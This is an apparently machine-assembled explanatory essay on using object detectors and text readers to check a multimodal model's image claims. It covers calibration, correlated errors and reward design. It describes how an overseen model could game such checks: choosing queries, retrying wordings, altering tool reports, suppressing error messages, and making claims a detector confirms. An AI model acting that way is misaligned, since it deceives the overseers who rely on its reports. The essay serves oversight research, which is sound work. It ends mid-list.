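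Doctors face the same problem with patients who probably have a disease. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes an 80-year-old man with symptoms and an assumed 80% chance of prostate cancer. The blood test detects 72% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 7% of healthy men. A negative result only lowers his chance of cancer to 55%.

Verbal labels for likelihood ratios can mislead because they leave out the starting probability. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives a rule of thumb that a negative result with a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2 makes a disease "unlikely". The warehouse tool's ratio of one sixth falls in that range, yet the claim remains more likely true than false.

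Real tools can be less informative than the one in the example. SAM 3's results on five selected frames in Paul and colleagues' apartment searches give a ratio of about 8.5 for "found", the same as in the example. The ratio for "not found" is 0.39, because SAM 3 missed more than a third of the objects present. A failed search would therefore lower the probability of a claim from 90% to only about 78%.

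The two reports have the opposite effects when the model claims that something is absent, as in "there is no ladder". "Not found" supports the claim, with a ratio of 0.90/0.15, or 6, and raises the overseer's confidence in it from 90% to 98.2%. "Found" has a ratio of 0.10/0.85 and lowers that confidence from 90% to about 51%. So if the detector reports a ladder that the model says isn't there, the overseer should treat the question as open.

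All these figures assume that the tool's error rates are the same on the claims the model gets wrong as on other claims. If the tool and the model tend to make mistakes on the same images, $f$ is higher for the model's false claims, and "found" is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

### Twenty claims and at least one miss

Longer descriptions make failed searches almost inevitable. Suppose a description contains 20 claims about objects, all true, and the tool's misses are independent of one another. The probability of at least one miss is

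$$1-0.85^{20}\approx 0.96$$

An overseer who rejects any description with an unconfirmed claim would reject about 96% of perfect 20-claim descriptions and 99.5% of descriptions with 19 true claims and one false one. The likelihood ratio for at least one unconfirmed claim is 0.961/0.995, or 0.97, so this result is almost no evidence of whether the description contains a false claim. For the rule to accept 95% of perfect 20-claim descriptions, the tool would have to find 99.7% of the objects present.

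The tool's misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because a dark or blurred photograph makes many objects hard to find at once. At the same average miss rate, the tool will therefore find every object mentioned in more of the perfect descriptions, but it will miss several objects when the photograph is bad.

Counting the failed searches works better, but only for very inaccurate descriptions. An overseer who rejects any description with seven or more failed searches out of 20 will reject about 2% of perfect descriptions and 55% of those with five false claims. The overseer will reject only 5% of those with one false claim, even though a single false claim may be the one that matters in a safety report.

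The overseer does better to keep the description and recheck the unconfirmed claims. If 90% of claims are true, a 20-claim description contains two false ones on average, and the tool leaves 4.5 claims unconfirmed. About 1.8 of these are false, so 40% of the unconfirmed claims are false, compared with 1.3% of the rest. If a second tool with the same error rates also fails to find the object in an unconfirmed claim, and the two tools' misses are unrelated, the odds that the claim is true fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a probability of 20%, and it becomes reasonable to reject the claim.

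### Costs and the cut-off

Whether 60% is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a false claim is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a true one, the overseer should accept a claim only when its odds exceed $k$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the overseer in the example should accept the claim after either report, since 76.5 and 1.5 are both above 1, so running the tool doesn't change the decision. With $k=20$, the overseer should accept only claims the tool confirms. With $k=100$, the overseer needs more evidence even after a "found" report.

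The detector's cut-off should depend on the same consequences. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false confirmations. The middle row of the table shows the tool used so far, and the other two rows show plausible figures for the same tool at other cut-offs. The last two columns assume the claim was 90% likely to be true before the tool's report.

| Cut-off | Present objects found | Absent objects "found" | Claim true after "found" | Claim true after "not found" |
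|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 30% | 96.6% | 39.1% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 10% | 98.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 2% | 99.6% | 78.6% |

A low cut-off makes a failed search more informative, and a high one makes a successful search more informative. Out of 1,000 claims, an overseer who accepts only confirmed claims would reject 45, 135 or 360 true ones and accept 30, 10 or 2 false ones at cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.3 is the best of these cut-offs. If accepting a false claim is $k=20$ times as bad as rejecting a true one, the weighted error totals are 645, 335 and 400, so 0.5 is best. With $k=100$, 0.7 is best. Habibzadeh describes a weighted measure that serves the same purpose for medical tests.

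A tool that reports its scores gives the overseer more information than any single cut-off can. In the table, 10% of present objects and 20% of absent ones have a best score between 0.3 and 0.5. A score in that band has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability of a claim from 90% to 82%. A best score below 0.3 has a ratio of 0.07, which lowers it from 90% to 39%.

In the method by Ren and colleagues, the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a detector's score $S$ changes the model's odds of answering "yes". The difference between the model's "yes" and "no" logits is the logarithm of those odds, so adding $\lambda(S-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, multiplies the odds by $e^{\lambda(S-\tau)}$. If the score is 0.4 below the threshold, the multiplier is 0.45 with $\lambda=2$ and 0.14 with $\lambda=5$. With the larger weight, the same low score counts as much stronger evidence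 for "no", which fits the sharp drop in recall that they observed.

### Why raw scores need calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that about 70 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ detections into bands by score and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

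Here $n_m$ is the number of detections in band $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average score. A value of zero is perfect.

*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) found that a detector's confidence scores depend strongly on an object's size. On COCO photographs, Grounding DINO gave small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52. A cut-off of 0.129 was needed to find half of the small objects, but 0.476 was enough to find half of the large ones. With a single cut-off of 0.3, the detector would find more than 70% of the large objects but fewer than 30% of the small ones. If it also wrongly reports 10% of absent objects as present, its failure to find a small object, such as a fire extinguisher on a far wall, should lower an overseer's confidence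 that the object is there only from 90% to about 88%.

Scores were also too low on average, by 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. The ECE for small objects was much lower, at 0.10, probably because most detections have scores near zero and dominate the average, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains for detectors in general. A correction that needs no labels cut the ECE for small objects to 0.05 but also let in more false boxes. Soon and Hsieh appear to have tested only images that contained the object they searched for, so their results don't show that an overseer, who doesn't know whether the object is present, should trust a low score more.

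Cut-offs don't carry over well between kinds of image either. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant detection, the best cut-off was 0.10 for OWLv2 and 0.24 for YOLO-World. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), which used LVIS photographs, chose a higher cut-off for OWLv2 (0.20) and a lower one for YOLO-World (0.15). Both studies chose the values that maximised a version of F1, which doesn't account for how serious a missed object or a false detection would be for an overseer.

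Changed conditions can also raise the miss rate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that set cut-offs on ordinary road images and then tested them on different ones. In one, the detector mostly erred by missing objects. In the other, recalibration made the scores more reliable in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. An overseer who calibrates a tool on well-lit warehouse photographs has no guarantee about its miss rate at night.

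### "Not found" comes without a probability

A detector scores the boxes it returns but gives no score for places where it found no object. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tested whether the probability that an area is empty could still be derived from a detector's output. They drew 50 random boxes on each street photograph and compared the predicted chance that a box was empty with how often it was. Two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, which were not designed to estimate this probability, had an expected calibration error of 0.9915, where 1 is the worst possible value. The boxes were small and nearly all empty, so the probabilities of emptiness derived from the detectors' scores must have been close to zero.

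Riedlinger and colleagues built a detector that estimates the probability that a box is empty. On boxes of the same size, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.003 for whether a box contained the centre of an object and 0.08 for whether it overlapped an object at all. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that always reported a 99% chance of emptiness would also do well when about 99% of boxes are empty. The new detector was also worse at finding objects, with an average precision of 49 to 55, compared with 57 and 59 for the two older detectors. An overseer with an ordinary detector has to get the probability from the detector's measured miss rate.

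### Calibration of text readers

The confidence score from a text-reading (OCR) program can fall when its accuracy improves. *Benchmarking OCR Pipelines with Adaptive Enhancement for Multi-Domain Retail Bill Digitization* (2026) ran Tesseract, a common OCR program, on shop receipts before and after enhancing the images. The character error rate fell from 25.0% to 18.4%, but average confidence also fell, from 78.1% to 68.7%. The error rates are approximate because the reference text came from a vote among OCR programs.

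A tool's confidence score also has to be calibrated for the question the overseer wants answered. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that high confidence in a token doesn't make it likely that a debit or credit relation is right. Similarly, a score of 0.71 for the characters "EXIT 8" doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that the whole sign reads "EXIT 8".

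The strongest recent results come from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language models that extracted fields such as totals and dates from invoices and order forms and stated their confidence in each. The probability that a randomly chosen right value had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUROC) was between 0.55 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model five times and counting agreements did no better, because it often repeated the same mistake.

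They then trained a small program on labelled fields to combine other evidence, including agreement with an OCR reader, image sharpness, the value's position on the page, and the answer of a second vision-language model. AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997. They chose an acceptable error rate among accepted fields and used labelled documents to find a cut-off that met it. On real invoices, where only about half of the extracted fields were right, the system could accept 28% of fields at a 5% error limit, 49% at 10% and 67% at 20%. Using the models' own confidence instead, it could accept less than 2% at the 10% limit.

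Part of this gain may not transfer to photographs. Position on the page was the most influential kind of evidence, and it worked because invoices repeat the same layouts, whereas warehouse signs have no standard layout. The limit also applies to accepted fields as a group, so an individual field can be much less certain than it suggests.

An overseer can calibrate an existing tool without retraining it. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a systematic study found that well-designed corrections applied after training can beat calibration during training. The labels take the most effort, since they must come from someone who can see the images. If 90% of the model's claims are true, collecting 100 false ones takes about 1,000 labelled claims. If the tool confirms 10 of those 100, its actual rate of false confirmation could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to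 18%, which puts the likelihood ratio for "found" between about 5 and 17. The probability that a claim is true after "not found" varies much less, from about 59% to 62%.

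## Whether the tools make the same mistakes as the overseen model

A benchmark tests a detector on objects the benchmark's designers chose, but an overseer runs it on objects the overseen model has reported. The model's false reports are not a random sample of absent objects. If the model reports a fire extinguisher because something red and cylindrical hangs on the warehouse wall, the detector may well report one too, for the same reason.

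### False confirmations on the model's own errors

Suppose a tool finds 85% of the objects that are present and wrongly confirms 5% of absent objects picked at random. A "found" report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.05, or 17. If the tool wrongly confirms 30% of the absent objects that the overseen model falsely reports, the ratio is only 0.85/0.30, or 2.8. The table shows the effect when 90% of the model's claims are true.

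| | Rate on random absent objects (5%) | Rate on the model's own errors (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "found" | 17 | 2.8 |
| Claim true after "found" | 99.4% | 96.2% |
| Claim true after "not found" | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| False claims confirmed, out of 1,000 claims | 5 | 30 |

The tool confirms six times as many false claims at the 30% rate as at the 5% rate, even though both percentages after "found" are high. This matters to an overseer who accepts a claim only when the odds that it is true are above 100 to 1. After "found", the odds are 153 to 1 at the 5% rate but 25.5 to 1 at the 30% rate, so in the latter case the claim needs more checking. An overseer who uses a benchmark's 5% rate when the actual rate is 30% will accept the claim without that checking.

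POPE's adversarial questions come closer to testing for shared mistakes than its random ones, but POPE uses dataset statistics to pick the absent objects it asks about, and a given model may invent different ones. To measure how often the tool makes the same mistakes as the overseen model, an evaluator has to collect that model's own false claims about labelled images and count how many the tool confirms.

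### What breaks when a tool is not independent

Some causes of shared error have nothing to do with how the tools work. If the tools get a crop from the overseen model instead of the original file, and the crop leaves out the third worker, adding more detectors only gives the overseer more confirmations of the same mistake.

The overseer also has to choose the queries. A model that chooses them can ask about forklifts and helmets and never search the whole image for people. It can also keep trying. If a tool wrongly confirms an absent object 5% of the time, and its errors on ten different wordings are unrelated, the chance of at least one false confirmation is

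$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

A model that tries ten wordings of a query and reports only the best result can get support for 40% of its false claims. Even if the ten wordings always find an object that is there, the likelihood ratio of "found" is only 1/0.40, or 2.5. The 40% is an overestimate because real wordings share some errors, but an overseer who receives one favourable result can't tell how many others the model discarded.

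*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in judging agents that operate a computer through its screen. A judge that receives a recording of the agent's work cannot choose which moments to examine again, and the decisive evidence, such as a changed file, may not appear in any screenshot. The paper's verifier takes its own screenshots and can run commands on the computer. On a set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% as the agent and had a success rate of 83.1% as the verifier. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because a verifier that guesses between success and failure will often be right. The result is also weak evidence about shared blind spots, because the same weights did both jobs. And the verifier starts from a summary that includes the agent's own descriptions of the screen, which could still influence what it checks.

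Tool reports have to reach the overseer unaltered. If the overseen model relays them, it can drop the person box that scored 0.34, or turn "EXIT 8, 0.71" into "the text reader confirmed the sign". This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model that has already written "two people" may dismiss the low-scoring third box as noise. The overseer also needs reports of searches that found nothing.

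An overseer can enforce all of this by controlling how files, queries and reports travel. The remaining condition is that the tool and the overseen model differ in their weights, training data and visual encoder, the component that turns pixels into vectors. These differences make shared mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. If annotators overlooked people in the background of photographs, two models trained on those photographs could both learn to ignore such people, including the third worker. Training the overseen model against a tool can also create new shared errors.

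### How correlation raises the chance of a joint error

Suppose two checkers judge the same yes-or-no claims, and each is wrong with probability $p$. Let $q$ be the probability that both are wrong on the same claim. The error correlation $r$ is the amount by which $q$ exceeds its chance level $p^2$, divided by the largest possible excess:

$$r=\frac{q-p^2}{p(1-p)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

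When the first checker is wrong, the probability that the second is also wrong is $q/p = p+r(1-p)$. The table uses $p=0.1$.

| Error correlation $r$ | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is wrong | Wrong when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint errors, and the proportional increase is much larger for rare mistakes. If each checker is wrong once in 1,000 claims, both would be wrong on one claim in a million if their errors were independent, but on about one in 10,000 with $r=0.1$.

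Checking the one-in-a-million figure would take an enormous number of labelled claims. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make this objection to safety-critical software that relies on several versions of a program. At the very low failure rates such software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli consider the other arguments for that assumption too weak to accept it.

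If the two error rates differ, the formula becomes

$$q=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A less accurate tool can be the better checker if its errors are less correlated with the overseen model's. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of claims. If a tool is also wrong on 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, both are wrong on 5.5% of all claims. If a tool is wrong on 20% but the correlation is 0.1, both are wrong on only 3.2%. However, the overseer then has more disagreements to investigate, on 23.6% of claims instead of 9%.

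### Separately written programs that fail together

The best-known test of whether separately developed programs make different errors comes from software engineering. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program, running them side by side and taking the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults.

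Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level but only for the one problem they tested.

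The programmers had not copied each other's code, so their shared failures needed another explanation. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and when they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Photographs plausibly have hard parts too. A worker half hidden by a forklift is difficult for any system that works from the pixels, so even tools that have nothing in common will have somewhat correlated errors.

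Shape of Code also describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the same specification. They used 23 programs in each of three programming languages and excluded those that failed the acceptance test.

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
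| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but when they failed, they often failed together. The counts are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that similar misunderstandings recurred in each. The shared specification may have contributed to some of them. An overseer who sends the same badly worded query to three detectors similarly risks having them fail together.

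### Vision systems and their shared encoders

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured shared errors in vision directly. Two accurate systems agree on most images just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for that. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which two systems are both right or both wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their error rates. Independent systems would match on a share

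$$c_{\text{exp}}=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)+p_1p_2$$

and the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Zero means the systems' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same images. When the two error rates are equal, $\kappa$ equals $r$.

One experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and image classifiers sorted them into 16 categories. The last column of the table shows what each value would mean for two checkers that are each wrong on 10% of claims.

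| Pair | Error consistency | Second wrong when the first is wrong, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks (ResNet-50 and CORnet-S) | 0.711 | 74% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 40% |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 16% |

CORnet-S, which has feedback connections modelled on the brain, failed on largely the same images as ResNet-50, which has no such connections. The highest error consistency in the study, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Networks from the same family were more alike on average, but the difference was small compared with how similar all the networks were. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this similarity makes combining such networks less useful than one would hope.

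All of these networks were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, so the experiment shows that changing the architecture does little to change the mistakes when the training data are the same. It doesn't test the effect of different training data. The images were also deliberately strange and the networks are now old, so 0.711 is not an estimate for a modern detector and a multimodal model looking at a warehouse. The low figure for a person and a network is a reason to value an occasional check by a sighted person, although the gap between people and networks may since have narrowed.

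Many multimodal models take their visual encoder from an existing model, which is a more specific source of shared error. A common choice has been CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP converts into almost the same vector. The researchers kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP but below 0.6 for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences within 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

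A system got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the multimodal models, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% that guessing would give for a pair. The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, including counting, orientation, text and the presence of a specific feature. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP as their encoder, were weak on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Larger CLIP-type encoders did clearly better on only two of the nine kinds.

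A correlation over nine categories is much coarser evidence than a comparison of individual errors. The researchers had also picked the pairs because CLIP failed on them, and the models date from 2023. Still, if an encoder gives nearly the same vectors for a picture with a ladder and one without, nothing later in the system can reliably recover the difference. A checker with the same encoder loses the same information, even if a different company built the rest of it.

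Mixing DINOv2's vectors into a LLaVA model made it better at such questions, but too large a share made it worse at following instructions. A narrow checking tool doesn't have to hold a conversation, so it can use an image-only encoder without this drawback. OWL-ViT, the detector in the method by Ren and colleagues, has its own weights, but its encoder learned from matching pictures with captions, as LLaVA-1.5's did.

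### Language models that check other language models

Region queries and panels of "expert" models use large models to check other large models. Researchers have measured shared errors among such models on a much bigger scale, though mostly with text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that reject an answer wrongly marked as correct will often choose the same alternative.

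Choosing a model from another company reduced shared mistakes only slightly. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. On the larger one, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Accuracy mattered more than company on the smaller leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were expected to agree about 13 points more often.

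Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An overseer who used one to check the other would have seen them agree on almost all of those questions, so the check would not have revealed the errors.

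Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even if they are different, which hides something an overseer can use. If a sign reads "EXIT 8", the model writes "EXIT B" and the text reader returns "EXIT 6", both are wrong, but the conflict warns the overseer. Only the same wrong reading produces a false confirmation. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that makes this distinction. It replaces the observed agreement with

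$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. This is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. CAPA then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy and rescales the result, as error consistency does.

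Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, similarity was still linked to score after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, an overseer who replaces an old checker with a stronger one may get fewer errors overall but more errors that the overseen model also makes.

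These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern has continued. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Law questions test knowledge, not sight, so the 87% doesn't carry over to images. The result is still a reason not to settle a disputed claim about a photograph by counting the votes of several similar models.

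A text-only overseer can also make the same mistakes as the overseen model, because both are usually language models trained on much the same text. If the overseen model guesses the hidden end of the exit sign from common wording, the overseer may find the guess convincing for the same reason. An independent text-reading tool helps only if the overseer gives its report more weight than the familiar wording.

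### What a partly correlated tool still adds

Correlated tools can still be useful. In the example at the start, a likelihood ratio of 2.8 still raises the probability of a claim from 90% to 96.2%. Two checkers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 are wrong on 6% of the claims they agree about, which is worse than the 1.2% that independence would give but better than 10%. A "found" report becomes worthless only when the tool confirms the model's false claims as often as its true ones. Knight and Leveson made a similar distinction when proponents of multiple versions attacked their experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* restates that they had tested one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. Rejecting that hypothesis leaves open how much a second version is worth.

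Ren and colleagues measured this fairly directly for images by running a detector on a multimodal model's own claims. Their combined detector score ranked a randomly chosen true claim by LLaVA-1.5 above a randomly chosen hallucinated one 84.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the detector carries information about this model's mistakes. Converting that result into a likelihood ratio requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. If the scores of true and hallucinated claims formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that confirmed 85% of the true claims would also confirm about 34% of the hallucinated ones, for a ratio of 2.5. The real curves could differ, but on this estimate the 30% in the opening example is much more realistic than the 5%.

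The same figure doesn't show how much of the problem comes from correlation between the detector's errors and the model's. A detector that was poor at rejecting absent objects would also confirm many hallucinations. Separating the two explanations would take a matching test on absent objects that the model had not mentioned. In one adversarial test, the method corrected 240 of the model's roughly 670 wrong answers, so the model and detector did not fail on all the same questions, but most of the model's errors remained.

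Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on answers written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had made less similar mistakes beforehand, though the effect was weaker after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The trained models also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the smaller model could answer but the larger one could not, even after training on the correct answers. A weaker system can thus hold information that a stronger one lacks, and an overseer hopes the same is true of a narrow detector or text reader.

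The evidence on how much each kind of difference lowers correlation is very uneven. For language models, a different company or architecture lowers agreement on wrong answers by a few percentage points, and Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even an unusual architecture may not lower it enough. For image classifiers, changing the architecture but keeping the same training data left most of the overlap in errors. Different training data and a different task plausibly lower correlation too, since a conventional text reader that confuses B with 8 fails for different reasons than a model that guesses a likely word, but this has been measured much less.

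Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates for each pair of model and judge against known answers, and the same advice suits perception tools. If a tool confirms 30 of 100 false claims collected from the overseen model, the true rate at which it confirms such claims could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. If the tool also finds 85% of real objects, a "found" result has a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4, so even this small sample rules out a ratio of 17.

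## What happens when a model is trained against perception tools

A tool that confirms 30 of a model's 100 false claims may confirm a much larger share after developers train the model on the tool's reports. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever earned a high reward, and a false claim that the tool confirms earns as much as a true one. Learning to make such false claims is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what its developers wanted the score to measure.

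How a model can do this depends on whether it only describes the photograph or also makes or frames it.

### Choosing what to say about a fixed photograph

Suppose a developer gives the overseen model 1 point for each object claim that a detector confirms and takes away 1 point for each claim it doesn't confirm. Claims that the detector can't test earn nothing. If the detector confirms a claim with probability $c$, the expected reward is

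$$c-(1-c)=2c-1$$

The table applies this to the warehouse photograph, with illustrative probabilities.

| Claim | True? | Chance of confirmation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forklift in plain view | Yes | 85% | +0.70 |
| A small fire extinguisher on the far wall | Yes | 30% | −0.40 |
| A ladder that the model invented | No | 30% | −0.40 |
| A third person, really a coat that the detector usually mistakes for one | No | 60% | +0.20 |
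| "The floor looks well organised" | Unclear | Not testable | 0 |

This reward discourages the invented ladder, as the developer intended. It also teaches the model to leave out the fire extinguisher, count the coat as a person and fill space with vague remarks. To penalise the omission, the developer would need a list of the photograph's contents from a person or another tool.

Even successful training can make a tool useless as a check. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the tool confirmed 765 of the 900 true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones. If training taught the model to make only the claims the tool confirms, 795 would remain, and the share that are true would rise from 90% to 96.2%. But the tool would confirm every remaining claim, so its likelihood ratio would be 1, and running it again would not help the overseer tell true claims from false ones. Real training is unlikely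 to be this thorough, but it can also lead the model to make new false claims that the tool confirms, and then accuracy could fall while the reward rises.

### What theory predicts about partial evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the overseer sees only part of the evidence. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of a model's attempts and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software, the overseer reads only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages.

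Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure the user knows about −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user discovers it later. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped it, which is worth 0, or hid a failure, so the overseer values the log at −3.

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value as the overseer estimates it |
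|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3.0 |

Hiding errors is worse than showing them but looks better to the overseer, so training favours it. With these numbers, training would stop favouring it only if the overseer thought the chance that a silent log hides a failure was above five-sixths. In experiments with a simulated overseer, Lang and colleagues found that the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted from theory.

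The general result uses two kinds of error. For a course of events $s$, let $G(s)$ be its true value and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value that the overseer estimates from the available evidence. The overseer's overestimate and underestimate are

$$E^{+}(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s))\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. Averaging over the events that it produces gives

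$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)-\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average value as the overseer estimates it. Training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose it arrives at a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Then $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and $J$ is lower, which is possible only if the average overestimate has risen, the average underestimate has fallen, or both.

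Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the model gives up real value to stop the overseer from underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. In the warehouse, a model that reports the coat as a person because the detector labels it that way is inflating its score. A model that lists 20 easily confirmed pallets and doesn't mention the oil on the floor is overjustifying.

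The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence, which holds for a detector with fixed settings and a given photograph. It doesn't predict how much worse the trained policy will be. It also leaves out models that describe events directly to the overseer, so it is a closer fit for models that frame or make pictures.

Telling the training method what the overseer can and can't observe sometimes helps. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. It worked in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't show that the overseer disliked the suppression itself.

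### Rewarding a model for pointing at what it names

Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, put perception tools into the reward of a model that answers questions about images and video. As the model reasons, it writes coordinates for the objects it mentions, such as a forklift at (825, 385). For ordinary photographs, their verifier, Argos, scores those points in four steps:

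1. An open-vocabulary detector searches the image for the name that the model used.
2. A segmenter outlines the object inside the detector's box.
3. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The average over all the points is the spatial reward, $R_{\text{spatial}}$.

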